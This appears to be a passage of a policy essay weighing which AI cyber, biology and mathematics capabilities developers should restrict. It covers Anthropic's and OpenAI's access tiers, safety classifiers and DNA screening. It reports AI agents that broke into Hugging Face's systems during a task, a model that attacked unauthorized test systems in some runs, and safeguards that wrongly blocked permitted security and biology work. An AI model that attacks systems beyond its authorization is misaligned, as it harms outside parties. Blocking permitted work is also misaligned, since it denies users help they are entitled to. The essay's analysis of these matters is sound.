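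Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Her *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports that two scored close to chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. That model compromised the UK institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs, but its great strength at tasks where an attack either succeeds or fails has apparently not made it a good judge of research proposals. A sample of 92 pairs is too small to rank the models, but large enough to rule out reliability close to a proof checker's.

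A weak judge wastes most of the benefit of a large search. Suppose someone tries to find the best of several proposals by a knockout tournament, comparing two at a time. The best proposal has to win every round, which means four rounds for 16 proposals and ten for 1,024.

| Judge picks the better of two | Best of 16 wins | Best of 1,024 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time (guessing) | 6% | 0.1% |
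| 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 77% | 35% | 7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table assumes that every comparison is equally hard. In practice, the best proposal would beat a terrible one more easily than it would beat a good one, so the true figures would be somewhat higher. The winner from 1,024 proposals might also be better than the winner from 16, even if it isn't the best. But someone with a judge who is right 60% of the time gets little more from the longer list than by choosing at random, whereas someone with an exact judge always gets the best idea on it.

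### How far the comparison transfers

Exploit development is the part of the chain most like proving theorems, because an attacker can test exploits on a private copy of the program and discard the failures. If a 9% success rate is good enough for open problems in mathematics, it could be good enough for an attacker too.

Finding vulnerabilities looks more like the Erdős study, because a person often has to decide whether a real fault is also a vulnerability. In curl's November batch, 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The Erdős study shows the same kind of gap, with 31.5% of the graded solutions correct but only 6.5% answering the intended question.

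This problem is less serious for an attacker than for a mathematician. Proving the wrong theorem leaves the conjecture open, but an attacker can still break in through a flaw other than the intended one. In ExploitGym, counting such cases raised Mythos Preview's total from 157 to 226. An attacker also doesn't need a new method. Eight of the 13 correct Erdős solutions were already in the literature, so they weren't new mathematics, but an old method works just as well as a new one against a computer that nobody has updated.

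The analogy is weakest when failed attempts are slow or risky. A laboratory that needed a week for each idea would take about 77 years to try 4,000 of them one at a time, and at a 9% success rate it would wait about eleven weeks for each success. That assumes each experiment gives a clear answer, which a novice's experiment often doesn't. An intruder in a live network may alert the defenders with one failed attempt. Unlike a theorem, a verified flaw can also become useless overnight, because software changes.

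A finished proof also needs no materials, production or delivery, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the hardest steps in biology. Success in mathematics is therefore no evidence about those steps. Mathematical results seldom lead directly to anything practical. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no "direct practical implications" of the October results, though he expected some to follow if people came to understand the ideas (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

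People also disagree about whether skill at mathematics is a sign of general ability. Marcus allowed that OpenAI's model might be a step towards general intelligence, but thought it might equally be a clever use of Lean in a field where answers are easy to verify, "with no generality whatsoever". Wei's verifier's law, that training works best where a program can score the attempts, gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously, as do the results on *TASTE*. However, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's skill at exploits to general improvements in coding and reasoning. Exploits are also easy to test, so this is weak evidence about biology.

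A better comparison would use a single field in which some questions have an automatic check and others don't. Biology may become such a field as computer predictions of experiments improve. Accurate predictions would let a model reject most of its bad ideas before any laboratory work, making the search more like search in mathematics. If the predictions were poor, the model would mostly learn to satisfy the predictor, much as a search for any acceptable proof tends to find the loophole in a badly written statement. Researchers could find out which was happening by testing a random sample of the ideas the predictor accepted, along with some it rejected.

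## Which cyber capabilities to restrict

An AI developer can block one step and leave the others open more easily in software than in any other field, because people often make separate requests to find a flaw, confirm it and write an exploit. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to do this by letting anyone use their models for ordinary secure programming and reserving exploit development for vetted customers. Their rules differ more on the work in between, which includes much of the searching for flaws and confirming them.

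A developer can limit the tasks a model will do, the people who may use it, or the output they receive, and Anthropic does all three.

### Limits on tasks

In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. Separate models called safety classifiers detect restricted requests and stop Fable from answering them, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Pogorelec reports that the November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep this arrangement for cyber requests.

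In Anthropic's tests on recent patches, Opus 4.8 reached nearly as many flaws as Mythos Preview but exploited far fewer. Falling back from Mythos to Opus 4.8 therefore removes a little of the help a user gets with reaching flaws and most of the help with exploiting them, even before Opus 4.8's own safeguards block anything.

In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic divided cyber requests into four categories.

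| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, evading security software, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
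| Benign | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

Anthropic tries to block exploitation and also what it calls "high-uplift" finding. The first two categories cover much of what an intruder does after breaking in. When Anthropic ran Fable on offensive tasks without trying to evade the classifiers, the model made no progress. Testers have sometimes bypassed safeguards of this kind, and Anthropic thinks nobody can completely rule out such bypasses.

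Claude Opus 5, another of Anthropic's public models, had looser limits, and Anthropic expected its classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. SecurityWeek reports that users could have it search source code for flaws, but not compiled programs, and that it blocked penetration testing and exploit generation. Having the source code is a rough sign that someone works for the company that makes the software, since outsiders often have only the compiled program. This doesn't apply to open-source software, because anyone can read its code.

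According to Anthropic, the difference between a legitimate penetration test and a crime is who does the work and under what authority. A classifier receives the request but usually has no proof of either.

### Limits on users

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers of access for vetted customers in October. Every tier includes Mythos, and the tiers differ in which safeguards remain. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* gives the current rules.

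| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability triage and validation | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

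All three tiers forbid some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. An individual must show a government photo ID. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must run background checks on its staff, control the devices they use, and give evidence of its security work, such as professional certifications or an accreditation. The US government helps review each application for Specialized Access. Anthropic normally records how everyone in the program uses the models so that it can look for misuse.

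The Hacker News reports that Anthropic tested the tiers with Opus 5.5 on 50 attack scenarios. Without approval, the safeguards blocked every scenario at the first prompt. They blocked 46 with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 scenarios, the same number as with no safeguards.

The classifiers therefore did nothing to stop attacks in Red Team Access, at least on this test. Protection against a dishonest customer in that tier depends on vetting, the cap on users and monitoring. If ten dishonest organisations applied and the reviewers caught nine, the tenth could have up to 75 people using Mythos to develop exploits.

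The result for Defense Access is harder to judge because attack scenarios don't test whether the tier lets through the triage and validation it is meant to allow. If it does, blocking 46 of 50 attack scenarios is a good result. Anthropic acknowledges that users in any tier may still find allowed work blocked. A matching set of 50 defensive tasks would show how often that happens.

### Limits on output

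Anthropic also sells the results of Mythos's work to customers who can't use the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how this works in Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning service. A customer selects code for Mythos to scan and receives each finding with the type of flaw, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested repair. The customer can't ask Mythos for anything else, such as an exploit for a flaw it has found. Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Claude Security without joining the verification program.

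Anthropic reasons that the riskiest behaviour occurs when people can directly access and steer a model. The program's rules apply the same idea to security firms. A firm may use Claude on a client's behalf if the client receives only finished work reviewed by the firm's staff. It may also sell a defensive product whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

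This design withholds weaponization but gives the customer the results of search and verification. It works well if most of the added risk comes from exploits. It also works well if the risk comes from the loop of proposing, checking and revising, because the customer can't direct that loop towards an attack. It offers much less protection if attackers mainly lack knowledge of the flaws.

Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns. But most commercial programs include open-source parts that many other companies use, so a flaw in one customer's code may also be unpatched in those companies' code. A dishonest customer could use Claude Security to find such a flaw, though they would have to write the exploit without Mythos.

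### OpenAI's tiers and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI's program for cyber defenders, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026. The Stack reported at the launch that Daybreak Blue gives vetted users OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and that Daybreak Red adds a model trained for security research. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists vulnerability discovery, secure code review and malware analysis among the uses of Blue. Red is for offensive work such as penetration testing. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most companies to start with Blue, because Red needs separate approval.

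OpenAI added a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model went first to selected Red customers, whose requests must come from approved networks by default. Google gave vetted defenders early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September.

Anthropic offers the same models in every tier and changes the safeguards, whereas OpenAI reserves some models for the upper tier. This difference may matter less than it seems. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Cyber better than GPT-6 Astra, its general model, on most cyber tasks, but Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. If Irregular is right, a customer who moves from Blue to Red mainly gains permission to do offensive work, with only some added capability.

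Anthropic and OpenAI also group verification differently. Anthropic puts vulnerability validation in its first tier and exploit development in its second. In mid-2026, OpenAI grouped validation with development when it reserved an earlier cyber model for specialized work such as red teaming and "exploit validation or development". OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the new model, which is also only for Red customers, as trained to "find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities". Part of the difference is in the wording, because Anthropic's term refers to confirming that a flaw is real, while "exploit validation" refers to confirming that an exploit works. But OpenAI is also restricting a model that is very good at finding flaws. In an early project, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity.

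OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the lower "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI may still release a model rated "Critical". ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the released version of Astra to defensive uses and planned to open its advanced functions in stages through Daybreak.

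A breach in July is a good reason to require safeguards during development. OpenAI agents in a test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. Limits on customers could not have prevented the breach, because no customer was involved. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed several of its safety practices after the breach and its early assessment of Astra.

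OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorized. To test this, OpenAI gave the model a difficult task in an environment with unauthorized systems that were easy to break into. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked an unauthorized system in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. At that rate, a thousand runs would still have about an even chance of including at least one violation. With safety instructions, OpenAI observed no violations. This training reduces accidents, but it does little to stop a user who lies about which targets they are authorized to attack.

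### Why block exploits and allow findings

Defenders can't repair flaws they don't know about, but they can usually repair a known flaw without an exploit, as Mozilla does. Blocking exploits therefore hinders them less than blocking findings would.

Anthropic's argument for allowing most vulnerability finding draws on security researchers' long experience with public disclosure. A report that tells defenders what to fix helps them more than it helps attackers, and Anthropic notes that the US government agrees. This is a good argument for reporting flaws, but it doesn't fully justify letting everyone search for them. An attacker who uses a model to find a flaw won't report it, so defenders gain nothing from that finding.

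A better argument, which OpenAI makes, is that advanced models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. How much this helps depends on how quickly people fix the flaws, and many maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new program for defenders in October, it wrote that finding vulnerabilities was easier than ever, but that its work with partners had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

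The exploit tests give another reason to start restrictions at exploitation. In mid-2026, the best models led other models by much more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Blocking exploit development in the strongest model therefore withheld help that was hard to get elsewhere. If ordinary flaw-finding had been blocked too, users could have got that help from other models.

In an analysis of malicious uses of AI, Anthropic found that attackers were using it in the later, more complex stages of their operations, and that it could link many parts of an attack together. Blocking exploitation breaks that sequence in the middle, unless the attacker can do that step another way. But the most common uses in Anthropic's data were for preparing an attack. Records of what attackers ask for also don't show how much the answers helped them.

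### Attackers who need only the flaw

Some attackers can turn confirmed flaws into working exploits without a model's help. A state agency, for example, may employ professional exploit writers but lack a list of confirmed flaws.

Suppose a model gives a beginner and an expert team the same ten confirmed flaws, which neither could have found alone. Without help, the beginner can turn one flaw in a thousand into a working attack, and the team can do so with half of them. The model, if allowed, could write exploits for 40% of the flaws, and its success on a flaw doesn't depend on whether the people could exploit it themselves.

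| Attacker | Expected attacks with findings only | Expected attacks with findings and exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.01 | 4 |
| Expert team | 5 | 7 |

Blocking the exploits removes almost all of the beginner's gain but less than a third of the team's. The block is therefore much more useful if the main danger is many unskilled attackers than if it is a few skilled ones.

Anthropic's limit on finding "high-uplift" flaws is aimed at skilled attackers. It allows Fable to find a flaw if many widely available models could find it too, and is meant to stop it from finding very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. The idea is sound but hard to apply, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until somebody has found it. A request to look for flaws in a file may turn up a trivial mistake or one that every other model has missed. Defenders also have the most to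 gain from the findings this rule blocks, so the rule makes sense only if they can get those findings through vetted access or a service such as Claude Security.

The limit also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating how serious it is when someone gets past a model's safeguards, and illustrates it with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had got a model to find Log4Shell just before then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the rating would have been high. Today it would be zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale uses a post-AI baseline, meaning that it compares a model with the other tools available, including other AI models. So each time another company releases a model that finds harder flaws, Anthropic has a reason to allow Fable to find them too, even though the total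 risk has gone up.

### Validation without exploitation

Anthropic's tiers are based on the assumption that people can confirm flaws without developing exploits. Security companies that specialise in simulated attacks disagree, at least about their own work. Escape, which sells tools for simulated attacks and belongs to Anthropic's program, argues that defence requires continuous testing that works through an attack as a real adversary would. Escape has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but a working exploit can be the quickest way to persuade an overworked maintainer that a report deserves attention.

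Whether verification can be separated from weaponization depends on what the defender wants to learn. A proof of concept is usually enough to show that a flaw is real. In Anthropic's patch tests, someone who insisted on an exploit would have dismissed six Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview had already shown to be real.

An exploit is much more useful than a proof of concept for judging how serious a flaw is. Claude and the maintainers often disagreed about severity, and demonstrating what an attacker could do would settle some of those disagreements. With only a proof of concept, a maintainer may have to treat a harmless crash as though it could let an attacker take control of the program. This takes extra time, but it is safer than ignoring a serious flaw.

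Separating validation from exploitation also works better for some kinds of software than for others. Turning a browser crash into an exploit takes extra work, which a classifier has a reasonable chance of recognising. But in many web applications, an input that proves an outsider can read private data is already the attack, so allowing validation also allows some exploitation.

Independent researchers lose most from Anthropic's arrangement. Only organisations can apply for Red Team Access, the higher tier, so a bug bounty hunter, who earns money by reporting flaws to companies, can get only Defense Access, however good their record. If a company doubts that a reported flaw is serious, the hunter can't use Claude to develop an exploit that might convince the company.

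Also withholding help with validation would probably do more harm than good, because defenders need that help more than attackers do. Anthropic's draft scale lowers the rating when a model's output is unreliable and an attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work. That makes sense, but the rating shouldn't be lowered when a program can test each candidate automatically.

On present evidence, Anthropic's division seems about right for complex software such as browsers and operating systems. It leaves most vulnerability finding and validation open to defenders and requires vetting for exploit development. The case for it would weaken if models that anyone can download became as good as Mythos at writing exploits, because the vetting requirement would then inconvenience defenders while doing little to hinder attackers.

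### Wrongly blocked work

Security professionals have complained about the safeguards for months. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Tim Becker had tried to resume several exploit development sessions with Claude and got the same error each time. If an earlier part of a conversation had triggered the block, even a simple follow-up could fail, and researchers had to start over.

Becker was doing the kind of work that Anthropic means to block for people it has not vetted. A complaint in November involved a much more ordinary task. In *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, Cornelißen (2026) describes a software engineer who asked Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to look for simple flaws in the engineer's own project. Claude found one with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer finished it with GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download.

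Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows people to test systems they own, so the engineer hadn't broken any rule. The block prevented very little, because an attacker could have switched to the same model just as easily. Cornelißen adds that, according to the FBI, attackers prefer models without such safeguards. But this is only one case, and it involved simple flaws, so it doesn't show that GLM 5.3 could replace Mythos for writing difficult exploits.

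The engineer could have applied for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Cornelißen thinks the requirement to let Anthropic keep the data will worry many companies, because a security review describes their unfixed flaws. Anthropic needs those records to catch vetted customers who misuse the models, but collecting them puts details of many companies' weaknesses in one place. Some organisations are already exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in systems they control.

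Anthropic's overall figures give little indication of how often its safeguards affect people who do security work. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of all sessions. If security work made up 3% of sessions and the safeguards blocked all of it, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards just as robust. If they are, and people made similar requests to both models, at least 60% of Fable 5.1's cyber blocks were unnecessary. But the number of blocks would also fall if the new classifiers had started to miss harmful requests. To show which happened, Anthropic would have to report how many harmful and how many legitimate requests each version blocked on the same set of tasks.

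## Which biological and mathematical capabilities to restrict

Anthropic's biology safeguards have also blocked a lot of harmless work. They divide requests by subject, separating topics such as virology from everyday health and education, whereas the company's cyber safeguards separate finding a software flaw from exploiting it. Dividing biology requests by step would be difficult because a question about a failed experiment might help with search, verification or weaponization.

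There are also more places to restrict biology than mathematics, because testing a biological idea takes materials and a laboratory. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological security (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), discusses prevention under four headings: general-purpose AI models, biological data, specialised biological AI tools, and DNA synthesis and laboratories.

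### Answers from general-purpose models

Until June 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, the company extended them to most requests about biology and chemistry, and an older model answered those requests instead. Anthropic said it did this because it was worried that well-resourced attackers would seek help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one gene therapy test, the models outperformed specialised protein models even though Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task.

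A narrower restriction is hard to define because useful research often involves dangerous substances. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic released the model with a very broad block, planning to narrow it later, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

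In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. In its tests, Fable 5 then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could ask about symptoms, test results and school biology, and clinicians got more help. Pogorelec reports that in November Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, but still blocked most biology research tasks and sent them to Opus 5. If Fable 5.1 blocked as often as Fable 5 did after the August update, Fable 5.2 blocked about 9% as many requests as Fable 5 did before it.

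These reductions are a poor measure of how much the blocks hinder professional biologists. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive if the request is harmless, regardless of who made it. It therefore counts a block as correct when a vaccine researcher's virology question goes to Opus 5. Even after the 85% reduction, Anthropic wrote that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research".

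Restricting biological capabilities could deprive researchers of a lot of help. Anthropic's own protein designers estimated that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster, and outside researchers could not get that help from Fable. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a quick backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable would reroute their questions. Biologists lose less because Opus 5, a capable model, still answers the rerouted questions. But this also means that the block denies attackers, like biologists, only the help Fable could give beyond what Opus 5 provides.

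### Access for verified scientists

Almost everyone who asks a professional question about virology has a good reason, so checking who is asking should do less damage than blocking the subject. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. When Anthropic announced plans for such access in June, it intended to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones, so a biologist still wouldn't get help with software exploits.

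OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its general models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to prove their identity and describe their research, which must fit the institution's mission. They can then use the models only for approved purposes, such as developing vaccines or analysing biological data. The agreement also calls for organisations to supervise their staff through channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person to watch for insider threats. Organisations must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting misuse.

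A pharmaceutical company probably already has most of this in place, but a laboratory of five people may not. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which gives selected institutions a less restricted service, acknowledges that standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Verification reduces that friction for institutions that qualify, but adds paperwork and closer supervision.

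OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life sciences model, only through a separate program. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), to join, an organisation must do research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. The program began in April with business customers in the United States and opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* reports that OpenAI also pays the access costs of selected developers working on early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines.

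All these programs control search and the advice used in verification, such as how to interpret a result or which experiment to run next, but they can't control the experiment itself.

### The companies' biological thresholds

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks define biological thresholds partly by whom a model would help. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers models that could help novices. Its "Critical" threshold, in the 2025 version, covers models that could help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model could also reach "Critical" by completing the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human involvement, which would mean proposing, checking and revising on its own. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers models that could help teams that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist.

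Both companies have restricted answers without waiting for proof. OpenAI first applied its "High" biological safeguards in July 2025 as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help novices enough to meet the "High" threshold. Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Mythos 5.2 had crossed its threshold for novel weapons, but Fable still blocks most biology research. Anthropic's stated concern is broader than novel weapons. It says Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities the actor "could not find anywhere else".

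Precaution is reasonable when laboratory evidence is slow and the possible harm is so great. But if a developer restricts a model well before it reaches a threshold, outsiders can't tell from the threshold what evidence would lead the developer to lift the restriction. Anthropic has described the subjects its classifier covers much more clearly than the results that would persuade it to allow them.

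### Specialised models and their training data

Some developers train models on DNA or protein data instead of ordinary text. These models propose biological designs or predict how well a design will work, so they mainly help with search. Their predictions can also provide a rough check before anyone runs an experiment.

A developer can limit such a model by leaving sensitive data out of its training. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained Evo 2, a model of DNA from across the living world, without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that an international group of more than 100 scientists has called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI.

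Restricting data on viruses hinders researchers who need the same data to study diseases or design vaccines, since a model that has learned less about viruses is less useful against them. The harm is smaller if the restricted data are a small part of the whole. Giving verified researchers access could reduce it further, much as it does when model answers are restricted.

US federal funding rules draw the line between search and physical verification, leaving most purely computational work open. In July 2026, the government ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes a passage that exempts purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" is involved. The policy applies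 when a project plans to make such a design in the laboratory. The White House will convene a group to monitor computational research.

OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind on predicting the properties of RNA sequences, and the best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 earlier scores by human experts. On a second task, generating sequences, its best submission ranked at around the 84th percentile. Identifying the best submission requires scoring all ten. A computer can do that quickly if the answers are already known, but testing ten new ideas in a laboratory could take ten experiments.

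### DNA orders and laboratories

Many experiments begin with an order for synthetic DNA, which a supplier makes to the customer's design. Screening means checking both the order and the customer. It limits verification and weaponization because both usually need physical material, but it does not limit search.

The US government first published guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening in 2010 as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In 2024 it required recipients of federal life sciences funding to use suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 it ordered a revision. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the main change is independent verification, since the earlier system relied mostly on suppliers' own statements that they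 complied.

Under the new policy, laboratories with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers on a public list. Those suppliers must send orders to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders to federal authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* adds that benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must get a verified screener's authorization before a job. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

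Most customers should notice little beyond identity checks and an occasional delay. Suppliers bear the cost of screening and record-keeping, and research institutions have to supervise purchases carefully. A recipient can lose its funding immediately for a violation and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

In June, leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists Nobel laureates and national security experts among the other signatories. AI companies have an interest in controls on another industry, but the DNA manufacturers' signatures make it harder to dismiss the letter as an attempt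 to shift the burden. NTI points out that responsible suppliers have had to compete with firms that save money by not screening, so these suppliers have a commercial reason to want one rule for everyone.

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a US Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Commerce Secretary to write rules for nucleic acid synthesis screening. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts under way. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States.

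Governments also regulate laboratories directly. The US Federal Select Agent Program controls who may hold and work with certain dangerous organisms and toxins. A July 2026 report from the Congressional Research Service, summarised by Legis1 (2026), describes a mix of federal guidance and industry self-governance beyond that program. Laboratory rules limit the physical part of verification and everything after it. They also require legitimate scientists to spend time on reviews, and when the government stops funding an experiment, scientists lose what they would have learned from it.

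### Which restrictions prevent the most harm

If physical work is what stops most people, controls on materials and laboratories seem the obvious priority. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of weapons programmes supports that view, as does the trial in which access to models did not help novices complete the core laboratory tasks. Physical controls also have the advantage that a DNA supplier can check an order in the same way whether the design came from Fable, a model that anyone can download, or a person working alone.

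A step that already stops nearly everyone isn't necessarily the best place for another control. In an invented example, a novice and a trained biologist each have a 20% chance of producing a sound plan unaided and a 60% chance with a model. The novice can carry out a sound plan 1% of the time and the biologist 50%. Restricting the model's answers cuts both people's chances of producing a sound plan from 60% to 20%, while a physical control halves their chances of carrying it out.

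| Restriction | Novice succeeds | Trained biologist succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 30% |
| Physical control | 0.3% | 15% |
| Restricted answers | 0.2% | 10% |
| Both | 0.1% | 5% |

Laboratory work is by far the novice's hardest step, but in this example restricting answers still does more than the physical control. It cuts the novice's chance of success to a third, while the physical control cuts it to half. The choice between controls depends on how much each one reduces that chance, and nobody has published good estimates of this for either kind.

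Both controls also prevent far more harm per biologist than per novice, since a novice was very unlikely to succeed anyway. Restricting answers can therefore be worthwhile even if trials keep finding that novices gain little. There are many more novices, so the controls could prevent more total harm among them if models do help them. But a group that sets out to cause harm can recruit trained people, so biologists may be much more common among serious attackers than in the population. Anthropic's emphasis on well-resourced attackers makes most sense for such groups.

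The evidence that experts gain a lot from AI models comes mainly from written exercises and specialists' ratings. It justifies some caution about advanced research advice, but not a permanent block on most biology research. A laboratory trial with experts would help settle the question. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has its own laboratory for physical biology work. The company could perhaps use it to measure how much its models help experienced scientists on harmless tasks.

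For now, broad physical controls and narrow restrictions on models' answers seem the best combination. Screening places little burden on ordinary customers and works regardless of which model gave the advice. Blocking answers to research questions places a much greater burden on the scientists affected, so a block should cover only subjects where a model gives experts a substantial advantage, and verified scientists should be able to get past it quickly. If experts turn out to gain little in the laboratory, even that narrower block would be hard to justify.

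### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct a mistake. Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology block in August and again by November, and could widen it if new evidence were alarming. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can no longer withdraw the model or add safeguards to every copy.

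The slowness of laboratory trials is a much bigger problem when a model's weights are public. If a trial like Active Site's found a dangerous level of uplift from a hosted model, the developer could respond within days. With public weights, the response would have to come mainly from physical controls, which is another reason to have those in place beforehand.

Developers who publish a model's weights can't tighten its safeguards later, so they need to make the important decisions before release. They can leave sensitive data out of the training set, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2, whose weights are public. They can also test the finished model more thoroughly than they would a hosted one and require stronger evidence that it is safe.

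Anthropic's concern about released models is also a reason the classifiers on its own model, Fable, screen for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. Anthropic worries that such a model could have nearly the same abilities and that its developer might release it without appropriate safeguards.

Withholding all weights would sacrifice too many benefits. Universities can study a published model closely, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' data to another company. Most models add little to biological risk. The case for withholding weights is strongest for a model that gives experts help they can't get elsewhere, and it weakens once equally capable weights are public. Each release of a stronger open model also reduces what blocks on hosted models such as Fable can achieve.

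### Mathematics and cryptography

No leading AI developer appears to restrict mathematical work as such. The classifiers Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. OpenAI made its 722 mathematics manuscripts public. Most theorems can't be used to cause harm, so restricting mathematics would slow research and prevent almost no harm.

Cryptography is the exception, because a system's security can depend on nobody being able to solve a particular problem. Restricting one step would not work well, because the factors of an RSA key are themselves what an attacker needs. Purpose is a better dividing line. Breaking, without permission, a key that protects someone else's messages is a cyberattack, which a developer can treat under the same rules as other attacks. Factoring a challenge number, or proving that an encryption method is secure, harms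 nobody and helps people choose better protection.

Retiring weak keys reduces the risk from every model and from people working without one. NIST stopped allowing US federal agencies to create digital signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys after 2013, long before the 896-bit factoring record of September 2026. In a draft published in November 2024, it proposed discouraging the use of 2,048-bit RSA keys after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. NIST proposed these dates because of the prospect of quantum computers, but moving to different methods would also protect against a faster way of factoring on ordinary computers. A sudden advance of that kind would be a reason to bring the dates forward.

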